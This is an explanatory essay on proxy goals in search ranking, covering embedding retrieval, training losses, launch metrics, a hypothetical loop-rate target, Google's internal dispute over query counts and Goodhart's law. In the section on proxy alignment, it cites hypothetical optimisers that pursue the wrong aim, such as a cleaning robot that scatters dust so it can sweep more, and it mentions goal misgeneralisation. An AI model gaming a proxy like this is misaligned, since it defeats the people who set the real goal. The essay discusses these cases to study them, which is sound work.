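# Proxy goals and unintended effects in search ranking

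## How a search ranker is tuned, and what a proxy goal is

A search engine takes a query, usually a few words, and returns a ranked list of documents. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) divides a search engine into a crawler that collects documents, an index that makes them quick to find, a ranker that orders them and an interface. The order matters because people give most of their attention to the top result and few go on to a second page. Traditional rankers mostly count the words that a query and a document share, while semantic search tries to match them by meaning.

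Engineers tune a search ranker by changing its parameters, or by swapping one version for another, until some measurement improves. They usually want people to find what they need, but no log file records that, so they use a measurable proxy, such as clicks. Tuning towards a proxy can have unintended effects, and people then say that the search engine "wants" clicks. Whether that means anything depends on which part of the system they are talking about.

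### One query, from typing to the next release

Le, Lu and colleagues (2026), who work on job search at LinkedIn, use the query "entry level data analyst" in *SAGE* to show that relevance is hard to judge. A posting may ask for "0–2 years of experience" without containing the words "entry level", and reasonable people disagree about how well it matches. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that handles such a query.

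A first layer tidies the query and may rephrase it. A language model then turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The system already holds an embedding for every job posting. To measure closeness it treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the query is (3, 4), posting A is (4, 3) and posting B is (12, 5). For A, the top is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For B, the top is 36 + 20 = 56, the lengths are 5 and 13, and the cosine is 56/65, about 0.86. A therefore ranks first.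 Without the division by length, B would rank first, 56 to 24, so the choice of formula determines the order of these postings before any click data is used.

The cosine can range from −1 to 1, though *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) notes that for text embeddings it mostly falls between 0 and 1. It tracks meaning only if engineers trained the embedding model with cosine in mind. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that for some simple linear models the cosine can be arbitrary, because it depends on technical choices in training that have nothing to do with the items. They argue, but do not prove, that the problem extends to deep networks. "Similar" therefore means close according to a particular encoder (the model that produces the embeddings). *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*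 (2026) treats the cosine's reliability as a property of that encoder and proposes a check for it.

The next step is nearest-neighbour retrieval, in which the system keeps the postings closest to the query. LinkedIn scores the whole collection, up to 1.3 billion documents, and keeps 1,000. Its retriever can also add weighted terms to the cosine for factors such as popularity and the searcher's network. WeChat Search, inside Tencent's messaging app, first finds promising clusters of documents, then ranks only the documents in them (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, *WeSearch*, 2026). Many companies use embeddings alongside an ordinary word index. *Retail Product Search* (2026), a paper on the retailer Target, lists Facebook, JD.com, Taobao and Walmart as other examples.

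Comparing two precomputed lists takes little computation but is somewhat crude. A cross-encoder reads the query and the document together, so it can detect finer relations between them, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the model must run in full for every pair. LinkedIn therefore sends only the top 250 candidates to its ranker, a small language model of this type. Business rules then adjust the ranker's order, and the searcher sees a page of jobs.

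The search engine logs what the searcher does with the results: clicks, applications, dismissals, and jobs saved to a shortlist. Engineers use the log to train the next version. Zhang and colleagues report that WeChat now refreshes its retrieval model every week, whereas it used to update the embedding model about once a month. Before releasing a new version, LinkedIn staff replay old queries against as many as several hundred candidate models, and a language model grades the results in place of human judges. The models that pass go into an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. Staff then release the winner to everyone.

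### What each stage maximises

At four places in this cycle somebody, or some procedure, pushes a number up.

Training is the most mechanical of them. The retriever learns from queries paired with relevant and irrelevant postings, and the main part of its training loss (the error that training drives down) is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine between the query and the relevant posting, s⁻ is the cosine between the query and an irrelevant one, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences between the two cosines affect the loss. Minimising a loss is the same as maximising its negative. If A is relevant, B is not and τ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.32. Lowering B's cosine to 0.66 reduces the loss to about 0.05.

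That formula refers to labels, not to the person who needs a job. LinkedIn's labels come from the language-model judge, which applies a written policy on what counts as relevant. For job search, Le and colleagues put the judge's agreement with human experts at 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement with one another is itself imperfect, at 0.78, and the judge comes close to that level.

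The ranker also learns to predict behaviour, and engineers have to decide how much each action counts in that training. For the model used to train LinkedIn's ranker on engagement, Borisyuk and colleagues gave clicks and applications a weight of 0.4 each, dismissals 0.1, and shortlisting and "bad fit" 0.05 each. Compared with equal weights, these weights made the model slightly better at predicting clicks and applications and slightly worse at predicting dismissals and bad fits.

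LinkedIn uses reinforcement learning to train a side component of its ranker, a summariser that condenses each member's profile and history for the ranker to use. Reinforcement learning scores whole outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is zero unless the engagement model can use the summary to predict correctly what the member did with the last document in the history. If the prediction is correct, the reward is 1, minus a penalty for length, plus a bonus for factual quality. A summary therefore counts as a good description of a member mostly if it helps predict the member's next action.

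People maximise the proxy goal when they choose which systems to launch. In a one-month test, WeChat's new retrieval system raised the click-through rate by 0.68% and article clicks per user by 2.27%, and cut the cost of retrieval by 41%. It now serves all of WeChat's search traffic.

The launch metric is subordinate to the goal the company sets for the team. *Applying Embedding-Based Retrieval to Airbnb Search* (2026) reports that three successive retrieval systems together raised conversion, roughly the share of visits that become bookings, by a relative 0.31%, and calls this "a large portion of the team's annual goal".

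The blog post *Optimizing things* explains that companies cannot tune a model directly for shareholder value because nobody can calculate how that value changes when the model's parameters change. Teams instead use proxy goals, which they can measure quickly and without much noise. Training loss is excellent on both counts but has the weakest tie to the company's goal. Daily active users are more closely tied to that goal but take weeks to respond. Teams expect, but cannot be sure, that improving one of these measures will improve the next one closer to the company's goal. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people push on it, describes how this expectation can fail.

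### Three things people call a proxy goal

Sometimes "proxy goal" just means a metric that people chose. *Robust Fusion of Semantic and Behavioural Signals for LLM Reranking* (2026) describes a music and podcast service that judges its rankers by "search success", which means that the user had a successful interaction with a result, such as streaming a track, following an artist or saving a podcast. A user who only wanted the title of a singer's new album, and read it off the results page, would presumably count as a failure. The goal in this sense belongs to the staff, who wrote down the definition and can change it.

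A model can also learn a tendency that isn't written down in any document. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. They scored each retriever's top five results from −1 (all machine-written) to 1 (all human-written). Retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured the machine-written text in almost every case, while results for the other retrievers were mixed.

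Huang and colleagues then gave this training to three retrievers that had not had it, using MS MARCO, a standard collection of queries and relevant passages. One of them, Contriever, dropped from 0.280 to 0.012 on MS MARCO. They call the shift consistent, which slightly overstates it. By a count of their published figures, 34 of the 42 pairings of model and dataset moved towards machine-written text and eight moved the other way. Still, the encoders stayed the same and only the training changed, so the result is good evidence that the training is a cause.

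Their explanation for this unintended bias is that passages labelled relevant also tend to be more fluent, so a retriever can learn to use fluency as a shortcut, and machine-written text is very fluent. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) emphasizes perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and argues that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) argues that the bias comes from training. In Huang and colleagues' own data, the strongest correlation between perplexity and retrieval score is only −0.033, so perplexity alone explains little of how documents score. But a small effect may be enough to decide which of two passages with the same content ranks higher.

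The last and strangest use of the phrase is for an aim that only the whole system of models, tests and staff appears to have. Airbnb's retriever compares embeddings and has no access to the team's annual goal. The A/B test doesn't rank listings, and no employee picks the homes a guest sees. Yet together they behave as if they were pursuing bookings, release after release. This aim is easy to spot and fairly harmless to talk about because it matches a goal that people had written down. An unwritten aim of this sort would be more worrying and much harder to prove.

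### When it is fair to speak of a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, which avoids arguments over what goes on inside it. Hammond and colleagues (2025) apply this test to collections of narrow systems in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They argue that it may be unreasonable to say a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but that ascribing that goal to the colony can predict its behaviour very well. Their software example is a hypothetical set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together they might shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues call the subject speculative and know of no case among advanced AI agents.

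The natural objection is that a ranker only computes scores. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best version of this objection. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible caps and picked one that works, not because the cap is trying to. Something can be optimised for a purpose without itself optimising for it. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone can't show whether something is an optimiser, because any object can be described as pursuing the objective of behaving as it does.

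This seems right about the scoring network, which does no searching. It is less right about the retrieval stack, which does search on a literal reading of the definition, because it goes through a billion documents and keeps the ones with the highest scores. But it maximises a score for one query, and has no representation of next month's clicks or of how the searcher's habits might change. Anyone who says that the stack "wants engagement" is describing the process that produced it rather than the stack itself.

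The tuning process has a better claim to having a goal than the ranker alone. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) measures agency by whether a system acts towards a goal, models outcomes, and adapts when the link between action and outcome changes. It allows a system to have a lot of agency through the interaction of much simpler parts. A ranker with fixed parameters doesn't adapt, so it keeps showing a certain kind of result even after people stop clicking on it. Together with logs, retraining, A/B tests and a team trying to meet a target metric, it forms a system that adapts within weeks. People do much of that adapting, and they have goals in the ordinary sense.

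The word "goal" is therefore useful when it helps us predict something that a plain description would miss, above all what happens when the proxy and the wanted outcome diverge. We can predict how a retriever will behave from the fact that it favours fluent text, without mentioning a goal. But saying that a team's goal is to raise bookings does help, because it lets us predict which future versions the team will release.

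### Proxy alignment

Hubinger and colleagues also describe proxy alignment, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser but has the wrong aim. It optimises a stand-in that was correlated with the base objective, the goal training selects for, during training. For example, a cleaning robot might optimise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This gets floors clean in training, but if the robot could scatter the dust again, it would do so in order to sweep more. Another robot might optimise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner, which works well until it finds it can collect soil from a potted plant.

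Training often can't rule out such stand-ins. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp and nothing else does. A system that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will behave identically, so a score based on the lamp can't distinguish them. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong aim in a new situation, test whether such goals lead to different behaviour there.

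Strictly, the term covers only systems that optimise internally, and there is little reason to think that the scoring network in an ordinary ranker does. The worry about the data still applies, because if two quantities always moved together in the logs, training on the logs can't distinguish between them.

### Unforeseen effects and accepted ones

An "unintended" effect may be one that nobody foresaw or one that people foresaw and accepted, and the difference matters when someone has to answer for it. Apple Music's engineers expected semantic retrieval to bring in some irrelevant results along with the useful ones, and in one version of their test they capped the number of results it could add. They also set a limit on delay, and *Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (2026) reports an added delay below 55 milliseconds for 95% of requests. They wanted neither effect, but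 they foresaw both and went ahead. LinkedIn also chose to accept a less thorough search at busy hours, when its system scores an average of about 130 candidate jobs per query instead of the usual 250.

The tendency to rank machine-written text higher was unforeseen, since the people who labelled passages for relevance did not intend it. An unforeseen effect can also go unnoticed for a while. During one incident at LinkedIn, the rate of poor matches in the top ten results rose by 40% in a week, but the closest engagement measure, the ratio of dismissals to applications, barely changed. Unforeseen effects can also be good. Airbnb's new retrieval system brought more bookings for new listings, which the team reports as an added benefit.

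An unforeseen effect can become an accepted one over time. If a team has read the work on machine-written text and still trains a retriever on relevance labels without changing anything, it has accepted the effect, perhaps for good reasons.

The following example is hypothetical, and nobody has documented a deployed system that failed in exactly this way. A company runs a semantic search system with a query rewriter, a model that rephrases the user's query before retrieval. Some of its customers also use a search agent, a language model that issues its own queries, reads the results and decides when to stop and answer. Staff notice that people and agents often send a run of near-identical queries, called a loop, and they take loops as a sign that the search is failing. They set a target of lowering the loop rate, the share of search tasks that contain at least one loop. In the logs, searchers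 who have found the answer and searchers who have given up both stop sending queries. The staff may well foresee and accept that the rewriter will add some delay, but they are less likely to foresee that the system could lower the loop rate by making people give up sooner.

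## Writing the target: the case of reducing repeated queries

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of the top goals of Bing's executives were its share of all queries and its revenue per search, so by those goals alone Bing should have kept the bug.

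People who got bad results had to rephrase their queries, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked good by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which increases revenue at first but then drives customers away.

The company in the hypothetical example wants fewer repeated queries. The Bing case suggests that bad results make people search more, so they may search less when results improve. But they also search less when they give up or believe a wrong answer. A target for repeated queries has to separate these cases from real improvement, which is difficult.

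### What a count of queries contains

Bing's query share is the number of distinct queries on Bing in a month divided by the number on all search engines. "Distinct" here means that if someone sends exactly the same query twice in a row within half an hour, it counts once. Rewording the query makes it count again. Bing can easily measure only the top of that fraction, its own queries, which Kohavi and colleagues split into three factors:

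distinct queries / month = (users / month) × (sessions / user) × (distinct queries / session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

The product can rise when search results get worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 users have 10 sessions each in a month, with 2 distinct queries per session, which makes 20,000 queries. Then the results get worse, so people need 2.3 queries per session, and a few stay away, which lowers the average to 9.6 sessions. The total is now 1,000 × 9.6 × 2.3 = 22,080 queries, about 10% more. The increase comes entirely from the extra queries users need in each session, and they are already coming back less often.

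Kohavi and colleagues give different advice for each factor. The number of users can't serve as a metric in an A/B test, because the design of the test fixes how many people see each version. Sessions per user, which they call the key metric, should go up, since satisfied people come back more. Queries per task should go down, but tasks are hard to identify in a log, so Kohavi and colleagues accept queries per session as a substitute. They say engineers should minimise this number only "subject to the task being successfully completed", because a fall may also mean that people have abandoned the task.

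They would also keep revenue per user out of the decision unless it is combined with other constraints. They extend the point to the ads a site buys on search engines to attract visitors. A long session may just mean that the ad brought someone to a mediocre page of results, so it isn't necessarily a reason to bid more for that ad.

Sessions per user can rise when a search fails, because someone who gives up before lunch and tries again afterwards has had two sessions. The metric also depends on people being able to switch to another search system. Employees who search their own company's documents will probably keep using the same one however bad it is.

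### Why a loop is ambiguous

The staff in the example take a loop as a sign that the search is failing. Hassan, White and colleagues, in *Struggling or Exploring?* (2014), studied how far this is true of long sessions on Bing. They searched four weeks of logs from March 2013 for runs of at least three different queries on one subject. Two consecutive queries belonged to the same run if they came no more than ten minutes apart and had a word, a top-ten result or a website in common. Crowd workers, who could see the result pages, then judged what the searcher had been doing in 3,000 of these sessions.

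They labelled 40% of the sessions as exploring (learning about an open-ended subject), 36% as struggling (having trouble finding the required information), and 23% as exploring with some struggle. In one struggling session, the searcher asked in several wordings whether H&R Block's tax software works for more than one year. In one exploring session, the searcher went from career advice to articles on employment to what a résumé is.

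Counting queries does not separate exploring sessions from struggling ones. Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 unique queries and struggling sessions averaged 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team that tried to shorten long sessions would therefore discourage people who were reading around a subject about as much as it helped people who were stuck.

What does separate them is how closely the later queries resemble the first one. Hassan and colleagues dropped words such as "the" and computed

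similarity = m / (a + b − m)

where a and b are the numbers of words in the two queries and m is the number of words that match. They allowed matches between misspellings, word forms and related meanings. Take "entry level data analyst" as the first query and count only identical words. If the next query is "entry level data analyst remote", the similarity is 4 / (4 + 5 − 4) = 0.8. If it is "data analyst salary", the similarity is 2 / (4 + 3 − 2) = 0.4. People who were struggling stayed close to their first query, while people who were exploring moved away from it, and all of the reported differences were significant.

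This supports the company's decision to define a loop by near-identical queries rather than by the number of queries, but it doesn't support treating a loop as a failure. The crowd workers rated fewer than half of the struggling sessions as successful, but only a minority (more than 15%) as unsuccessful. In the rest, they judged that the searcher had found part of what was needed. The workers were guessing from a log of other people's searches, and their guesses differed a good deal, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for the type of session and 0.62 for its success.

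*Struggling and Success in Web Search* (Odijk, White and colleagues, 2015) describes a search in which repeated queries helped. In June 2014, someone typed "us open", then "us open golf", then "us open golf 2013 live", which had the wrong year. Their fourth query, "watch us open live streaming", led them to click on a page with the stream 51 seconds after they started. If Bing had responded to the third query with a notice that the tournament was over, this would have been true of 2013, but the person might well have given up after fewer queries without finding the stream.

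Odijk and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ageev and colleagues, in which crowd workers searched for answers to questions of varying difficulty. The more successful searchers issued more queries and looked at more pages. People often succeed at hard tasks by persisting, so a low loop rate on those tasks is not obviously desirable.

Hassan and colleagues studied only long sessions, and this remaining gap in the evidence matters most for the target. As they point out, a person can also fail without struggling, by sending one query and giving up. That search has no loop, so it counts as good in the company's loop rate.

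### A thousand tasks

The numbers in this example are invented. Under the old system, 700 of 1,000 search tasks succeed at once, 200 succeed after a loop, and 100 fail after a loop. The loop rate is 30% and the success rate is 90%.

The company builds two candidates to replace it. One has better retrieval. The other shows a short, confident answer above the results, and for difficult queries the answer is often plausible and wrong. Of the 300 people who would have repeated their queries, 150 believe the answer and stop. If they had kept searching, 120 of those 150 would have found what they needed.

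| Outcome of 1,000 tasks | Old system | Better retrieval | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at once | 700 | 840 | 700 |
| Loop, then success | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| Loop, then failure | 100 | 60 | 70 |
| Stopped early, unsolved | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| **Loop rate** | 30% | 16% | 15% |
| **Success rate** | 90% | 94% | 78% |

If staff launch the candidate with the lower loop rate, they launch the one that gives wrong answers. Its loop rate is only one percentage point lower, and 160 more people in every thousand go without a correct answer than would have with better retrieval. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, as long as staff compare several ways of writing the answer and people stop searching soonest when the answer sounds most certain.

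The obvious alternative ratios don't solve the problem. Suppose a task without a loop takes one query and a task with a loop takes four. The average number of queries per task is then 1.90 for the old system, 1.48 for better retrieval and 1.45 for the wrong answer, so the worst system again ranks first. Dividing the total number of queries by the number of successful tasks gives 2.11, 1.57 and 1.86. Better retrieval now ranks first, but the wrong answer still ranks ahead of the old system, so staff would have launched it if it had been the only candidate.

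Looking only at successful tasks ranks the worst system first, even though this seems to be what "subject to the task being successfully completed" means. The share of successful tasks that contain a loop is 22.2% for the old system, 10.6% for better retrieval and 10.3% for the wrong answer. The wrong answer has the lowest share because the calculation excludes the people it misled.

### Making success a condition

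What does work here is a condition on all the tasks together. Write L for the loop rate of a version v and S for its success rate:

minimise L(v), subject to S(v) ≥ S(old system)

The old system's success rate is 90%, so the version with the wrong answer is out by 12 points, and better retrieval wins.

Under this condition, success above the floor doesn't count, so a version with 90% success and a 10% loop rate would beat better retrieval, which has 94% success and a 16% loop rate. A company that dislikes this should make success the target and keep the loop rate as a clue about where the search needs work. Companies target the loop rate mainly because they can read it from a log, unlike success.

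So staff have to infer success, and the easiest way is to assume that people who stop searching have found what they wanted. Suppose the staff classify every loop correctly and count everyone who stops without a loop as a success. The version with the wrong answer then has a measured success rate of (700 + 80 + 150) / 1,000 = 93%, because the 150 people who were fooled count as successes. That version passes the condition and has the lowest loop rate, so the condition doesn't change which version wins.

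The usual way to validate such a rule, checking it against last year's logs, wouldn't catch this. Under the old system, 700 people stopped without a loop and all 700 had succeeded, so the rule would look perfect. The new feature changed why people stop. Under the new version, 850 people stop without a loop but only 700 of them have succeeded, so the rule is right 82% of the time.

Researchers who use a lack of further activity as evidence tend to be more careful than that. Odijk and colleagues searched a week of Bing logs for struggling tasks, meaning tasks of at least three queries in which the first two led to nothing the person found worth reading. They counted a task as a failure if, after the last query, the person clicked on nothing or came back from every click within ten seconds. They counted it as a success if the person clicked on a result and then did nothing further for at least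 30 seconds, even if the person never returned. They left out the cases in between. By this rule, about 40% of nearly 7.5 million struggling tasks succeeded.

The successful tasks were slightly shorter than the unsuccessful ones, so a longer loop is, on average, a weak sign of failure. The rule seems reasonable for describing how people search, which was the aim of Odijk and colleagues. It would be risky as a launch condition, because a search counts as a success even when someone clicks on a wrong page, reads it for a minute and believes what it says.

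The rule can also err the other way, because a person who reads the answer on the results page has no reason to click. Ben Gomes, a former head of search at Google, explains in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) that Google built features such as "featured snippets" to give people short facts on the results page. Pages loaded slowly on early phones, and somebody who only wanted a sports score shouldn't have had to open one. Treating every search without a click as a failure would misclassify many of these searches, but treating them all as successes would again count wrong answers as successes.

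Asking the searchers doesn't solve the problem either, because the 150 people think they have the right answer. Somebody has to check the answers against a reliable source, and the sample has to include tasks that ended after one query, where nothing looks wrong. The sample can be small, since 150 of the 850 tasks without a loop in the example are failures, and a random sample of 50 of those tasks would contain about nine. The check doesn't have to catch every failure, because if it leads staff to recognise just 31 of the 150, the measured success rate falls to 89.9% and the version fails the condition.

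### Google's dispute over counting queries

In 2019, people at Google argued about using the number of queries as a metric, though the pressure in that case was to increase it. Their emails became public through the US government's antitrust case over Google's dominance in search. Government lawyers chose which emails to show, so the emails give a partial picture, but the people who wrote them were not writing for a court.

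Gomes (2018) wrote to two colleagues in November 2018 that it was right to pursue growth but that benefit to users had to come first, and he mentioned excessive notifications as a way to do long-term damage. In early February 2019, the company was about to publish its internal goals for the year, including one to increase commercial queries by 2%. Gomes (2019) discussed the goals in *Getting ridiculous*, an email chain that later became a trial exhibit, with Nick Fox, the head of product for search, and Shashi Thakur, who led much of its engineering.

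Thakur compared search to a shopping mall in which each store is a task, each product viewed is a query, and each purchase is an ad click. The search team wanted people to come often and visit many stores, but it also wanted each store visit to be efficient, which might mean viewing fewer products. He expected this efficiency to reduce queries in the short run and increase them in the long run. He concluded that the team could fine-tune for queries only if it abandoned its work on efficiency. He wanted to count tasks, which he called journeys, per daily user, but this metric was still in development.

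To get around the problem, Fox suggested that the team add up the effects of changes that brought in more queries and leave out changes that saved people a query. He thought the ads team handled its own targets roughly this way. Thakur objected that both kinds of change affected the same product and the same user, and that they worked against each other. Thakur's argument seems the stronger one, because under Fox's scheme an engineer who spared people a second query would get no credit for it.

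The pressure grew on 5 February, when Jerry Dischler of the ads group declared a "code yellow", Google's term for a problem that needs urgent attention. In his email, preserved in *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), he attributed the problem partly to query growth that had fallen well behind the forecast. The next day Gomes wrote that his team was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate a loss of queries, but not a loss of revenue.

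The code yellow ended after seven weeks, when Google had met its revenue criteria. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, wrote to Gomes that the weakness in queries continued and would need "drastic steps". Gomes drafted an annoyed reply, saying that Google could easily raise queries for a while in ways that were bad for users. Goodwin's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was ‘too involved with ads’* quotes his examples: turning off spelling correction, turning off ranking improvements and putting suggested refinements all over the page.

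In the draft, Gomes also gave a less obvious warning that queries would have a "subtly bad effect as a launch metric" even if Google decided against the bad things. The metric could plausibly do this by affecting which ordinary changes get launched. Suppose one team improves spelling correction, so that 1% of searchers no longer need a second query, and another team adds a box of related searches that 1% of people click on. Both are reasonable changes, but if Google launches only what increases queries, it will launch the second and not the first. After a few hundred such decisions, people have to search more for the same result.

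Gomes told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that he had been listing "things that we would never do", and that he could not imagine turning off spelling correction. He said he had written the draft in a moment of annoyance and did not believe he had sent it. He also agreed that more queries mean more revenue for Google. His testimony fairly answers the suspicion that Google planned to sabotage its own search engine, and nothing in these emails shows such a plan. It doesn't remove his own subtler worry, which could come true without anyone doing anything outrageous.

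Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs May Explain Why Search Sucks So Bad Now* quotes critics who believe Google made search worse to make money. A Google spokesperson replied that its ad systems do not affect organic (unpaid) results. That may well be true, but it concerns how Google ranks pages, and the dispute was about how Google decides which changes to launch. One of the critics, the lawyer Lee Hepner, argues that being able to degrade a product without losing many users is a sign of monopoly. If he is right about Google, then sessions per user, the metric Kohavi and colleagues recommend for Bing, would be a much weaker warning sign for Google, because unhappy users would come back anyway.

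Gomes and Raghavan settled on a different metric, which they called the semantic user need, or SUN. It groups a series of queries with similar meanings and counts them once, so a question rephrased four times counts as one need. Gomes said they wanted a measure that would capture growth and always be positive for users.

Counting needs is better than counting queries. If most of the extra queries during the Bing bug were rewordings, a count of needs would have risen much less, or not at all. But this change only removes the reward for making people repeat themselves. In the example of 1,000 tasks, all three systems get the same count of 1,000 needs, even though one leaves 220 of them unmet. The count also depends heavily on how similar two queries must be to be grouped as one need. If the grouping is too strict, "us open golf" and "watch us open live streaming" become two needs, and a struggling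 searcher's rewordings are again counted as growth.

### Writing the target down

Before anyone tunes the system, the staff in the example should write down the outcome they want, the proxy they will measure, and every way they can think of to improve the proxy without improving the outcome.

They might write the outcome as "The searcher gets correct information that meets the need, or learns correctly that the system doesn't have it." The second half covers cases where stopping early is good. Under the old system, 100 people loop and then fail. If the information they want isn't in the collection, a message saying so after the first query would spare them the effort. It would lower the loop rate from 30% to 20% without reducing the number of successes. But the same message would do harm if it also appeared to the 200 people who loop and then succeed.

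The proxy "fewer loops" needs more detail. A usable version might be "the share of tasks in which a person types at least three queries, each within ten minutes of the last and each at least 0.8 similar to the first." Fixing these numbers in advance matters more than their exact values. The definition should refer to what people type, because the query rewriter could otherwise lower the measured share by rephrasing each query differently, even if people still repeat their queries. If staff measure similarity with embeddings, they should keep the same encoder throughout, since a new one can change which queries count as near-identical.

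The list of ways to move the proxy is the part that people tend to skip. For the loop rate it would include at least these:

- The system gives a plausible wrong answer, and people believe it.
- Searching gets slower or more awkward, perhaps because the rewriter adds a delay, and people give up after one try.
- People take the question to a colleague or another search engine. Hassan and colleagues cite work by White and Dumais in which a run of queries without clicks helped to predict that someone was about to switch.
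- The interface refuses a query that resembles the last one, or engineers penalise a search agent for repeating itself.
- Suggested queries lead people away from what they wanted. Their next query looks different, so there is no loop. Odijk and colleagues cite a study by Savenkov and Agichtein in which hints specific to the task improved both success and satisfaction, while generic hints made both worse.
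- Somebody changes the similarity threshold or the time limit. Even with the limit unchanged, a retry that comes eleven minutes later falls into a new task.
- The mix of tasks changes. If the company adds 500 easy lookups that never loop to the original 1,000 tasks, the loop rate falls from 30% to 20% and nobody is better off. If the 100 people who fail stop using the system altogether, it falls to 22%.

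Staff can deal with some of these effects through the definition, for example by freezing the threshold and comparing the same kinds of task before and after. To detect false answers and users who give up early, they need a success check that includes short searches. Other effects need a guardrail metric, a measure that a change must not worsen, such as delay or the number of people who leave. Staff should also record any remaining effects as foreseen and accepted.

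One way to extend the list is to ask how an employee who didn't care about the searchers would hit the target by Friday. Gomes gave three answers for Google's query count in one irritated email. The quickest methods deserve attention first, because better retrieval may take a team a year, while making the search engine's answers sound more confident takes an afternoon.

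## Judging how far a target can be pushed

The staff in the example have a written target and a list of ways the loop rate could fall without helping anyone, but they still have to decide how hard to push. If they compare three versions of the search system and launch the one with the lowest loop rate, they are pushing gently. If they compare three hundred, or train a model directly on the loop rate, they are pushing much harder, and a proxy that was good enough for choosing among three versions may no longer be adequate.

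Some errors in a proxy only make the gains from pushing it smaller than they look, while others turn gains into losses. A team can look for several of the dangerous ones before launch. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. People often cite it as if every proxy failed when pushed, which is too strong.

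### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. Its examples involve wind speeds, school tests and dead cobras, so the search examples below are invented.

A document ranks first partly because it is relevant and partly because its score is too high. Selecting for high scores also selects for error, so the top result tends to be less relevant than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable, since no proxy is exact.

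Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose all of the company's past versions had loop rates between 25% and 35%, and within this range, versions with fewer loops had more successful searches. A version with a loop rate of 2% would be far outside that range. Some questions take several attempts however good the retrieval is, so the most likely explanation would be that people have stopped trying.

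Regressional and extremal failures can happen when staff only choose among existing options, while causal Goodhart occurs when staff intervene and the intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Normally, good results make a person feel that the question is settled, so they stop searching. A short, confident answer above the results, like the one in the example of 1,000 tasks, can produce that feeling even without good results. Staff can also change the metric directly, for instance by making the interface refuse a repeated query.

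Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. The best-known case in search is publishers who write pages to suit a ranker, but it can also happen inside the company. If a team's bonus depends on the loop rate, somebody may send difficult questions to a help desk so that those questions don't count as searches. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such responses to a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

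The mechanisms need different remedies, so it helps to know which one is at work. Better measurement reduces regressional error, but a confident wrong answer would still lower the loop rate even if the rate were measured perfectly.

### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

A simple case shows how much damage regressional error does on its own. Suppose each document has a true value G, and the ranker's score is

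M = G + E

where E is error. G and E are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they vary equally, a high score is on average half value and half error, so a document with score m is worth m/2 on average.

The standard deviation of M is √2. The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best score among 10 documents averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18, and the value of that document averages 1.09. The largest of 1,000 draws averages 3.24, so the best score among 1,000 documents averages 4.58, and the value of that document averages 2.29.

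| Documents to choose from | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, with rare glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

As the pool grows from 10 to 1,000 documents, the gap between the top-scoring document's score and its value roughly doubles, from 1.09 to 2.29, so anyone who takes the score literally will be more disappointed. But the value of the top-scoring document also roughly doubles, so the larger pool is still the better one to choose from. At every pool size, the top-scoring document is about 71% as valuable as the best document in the pool.

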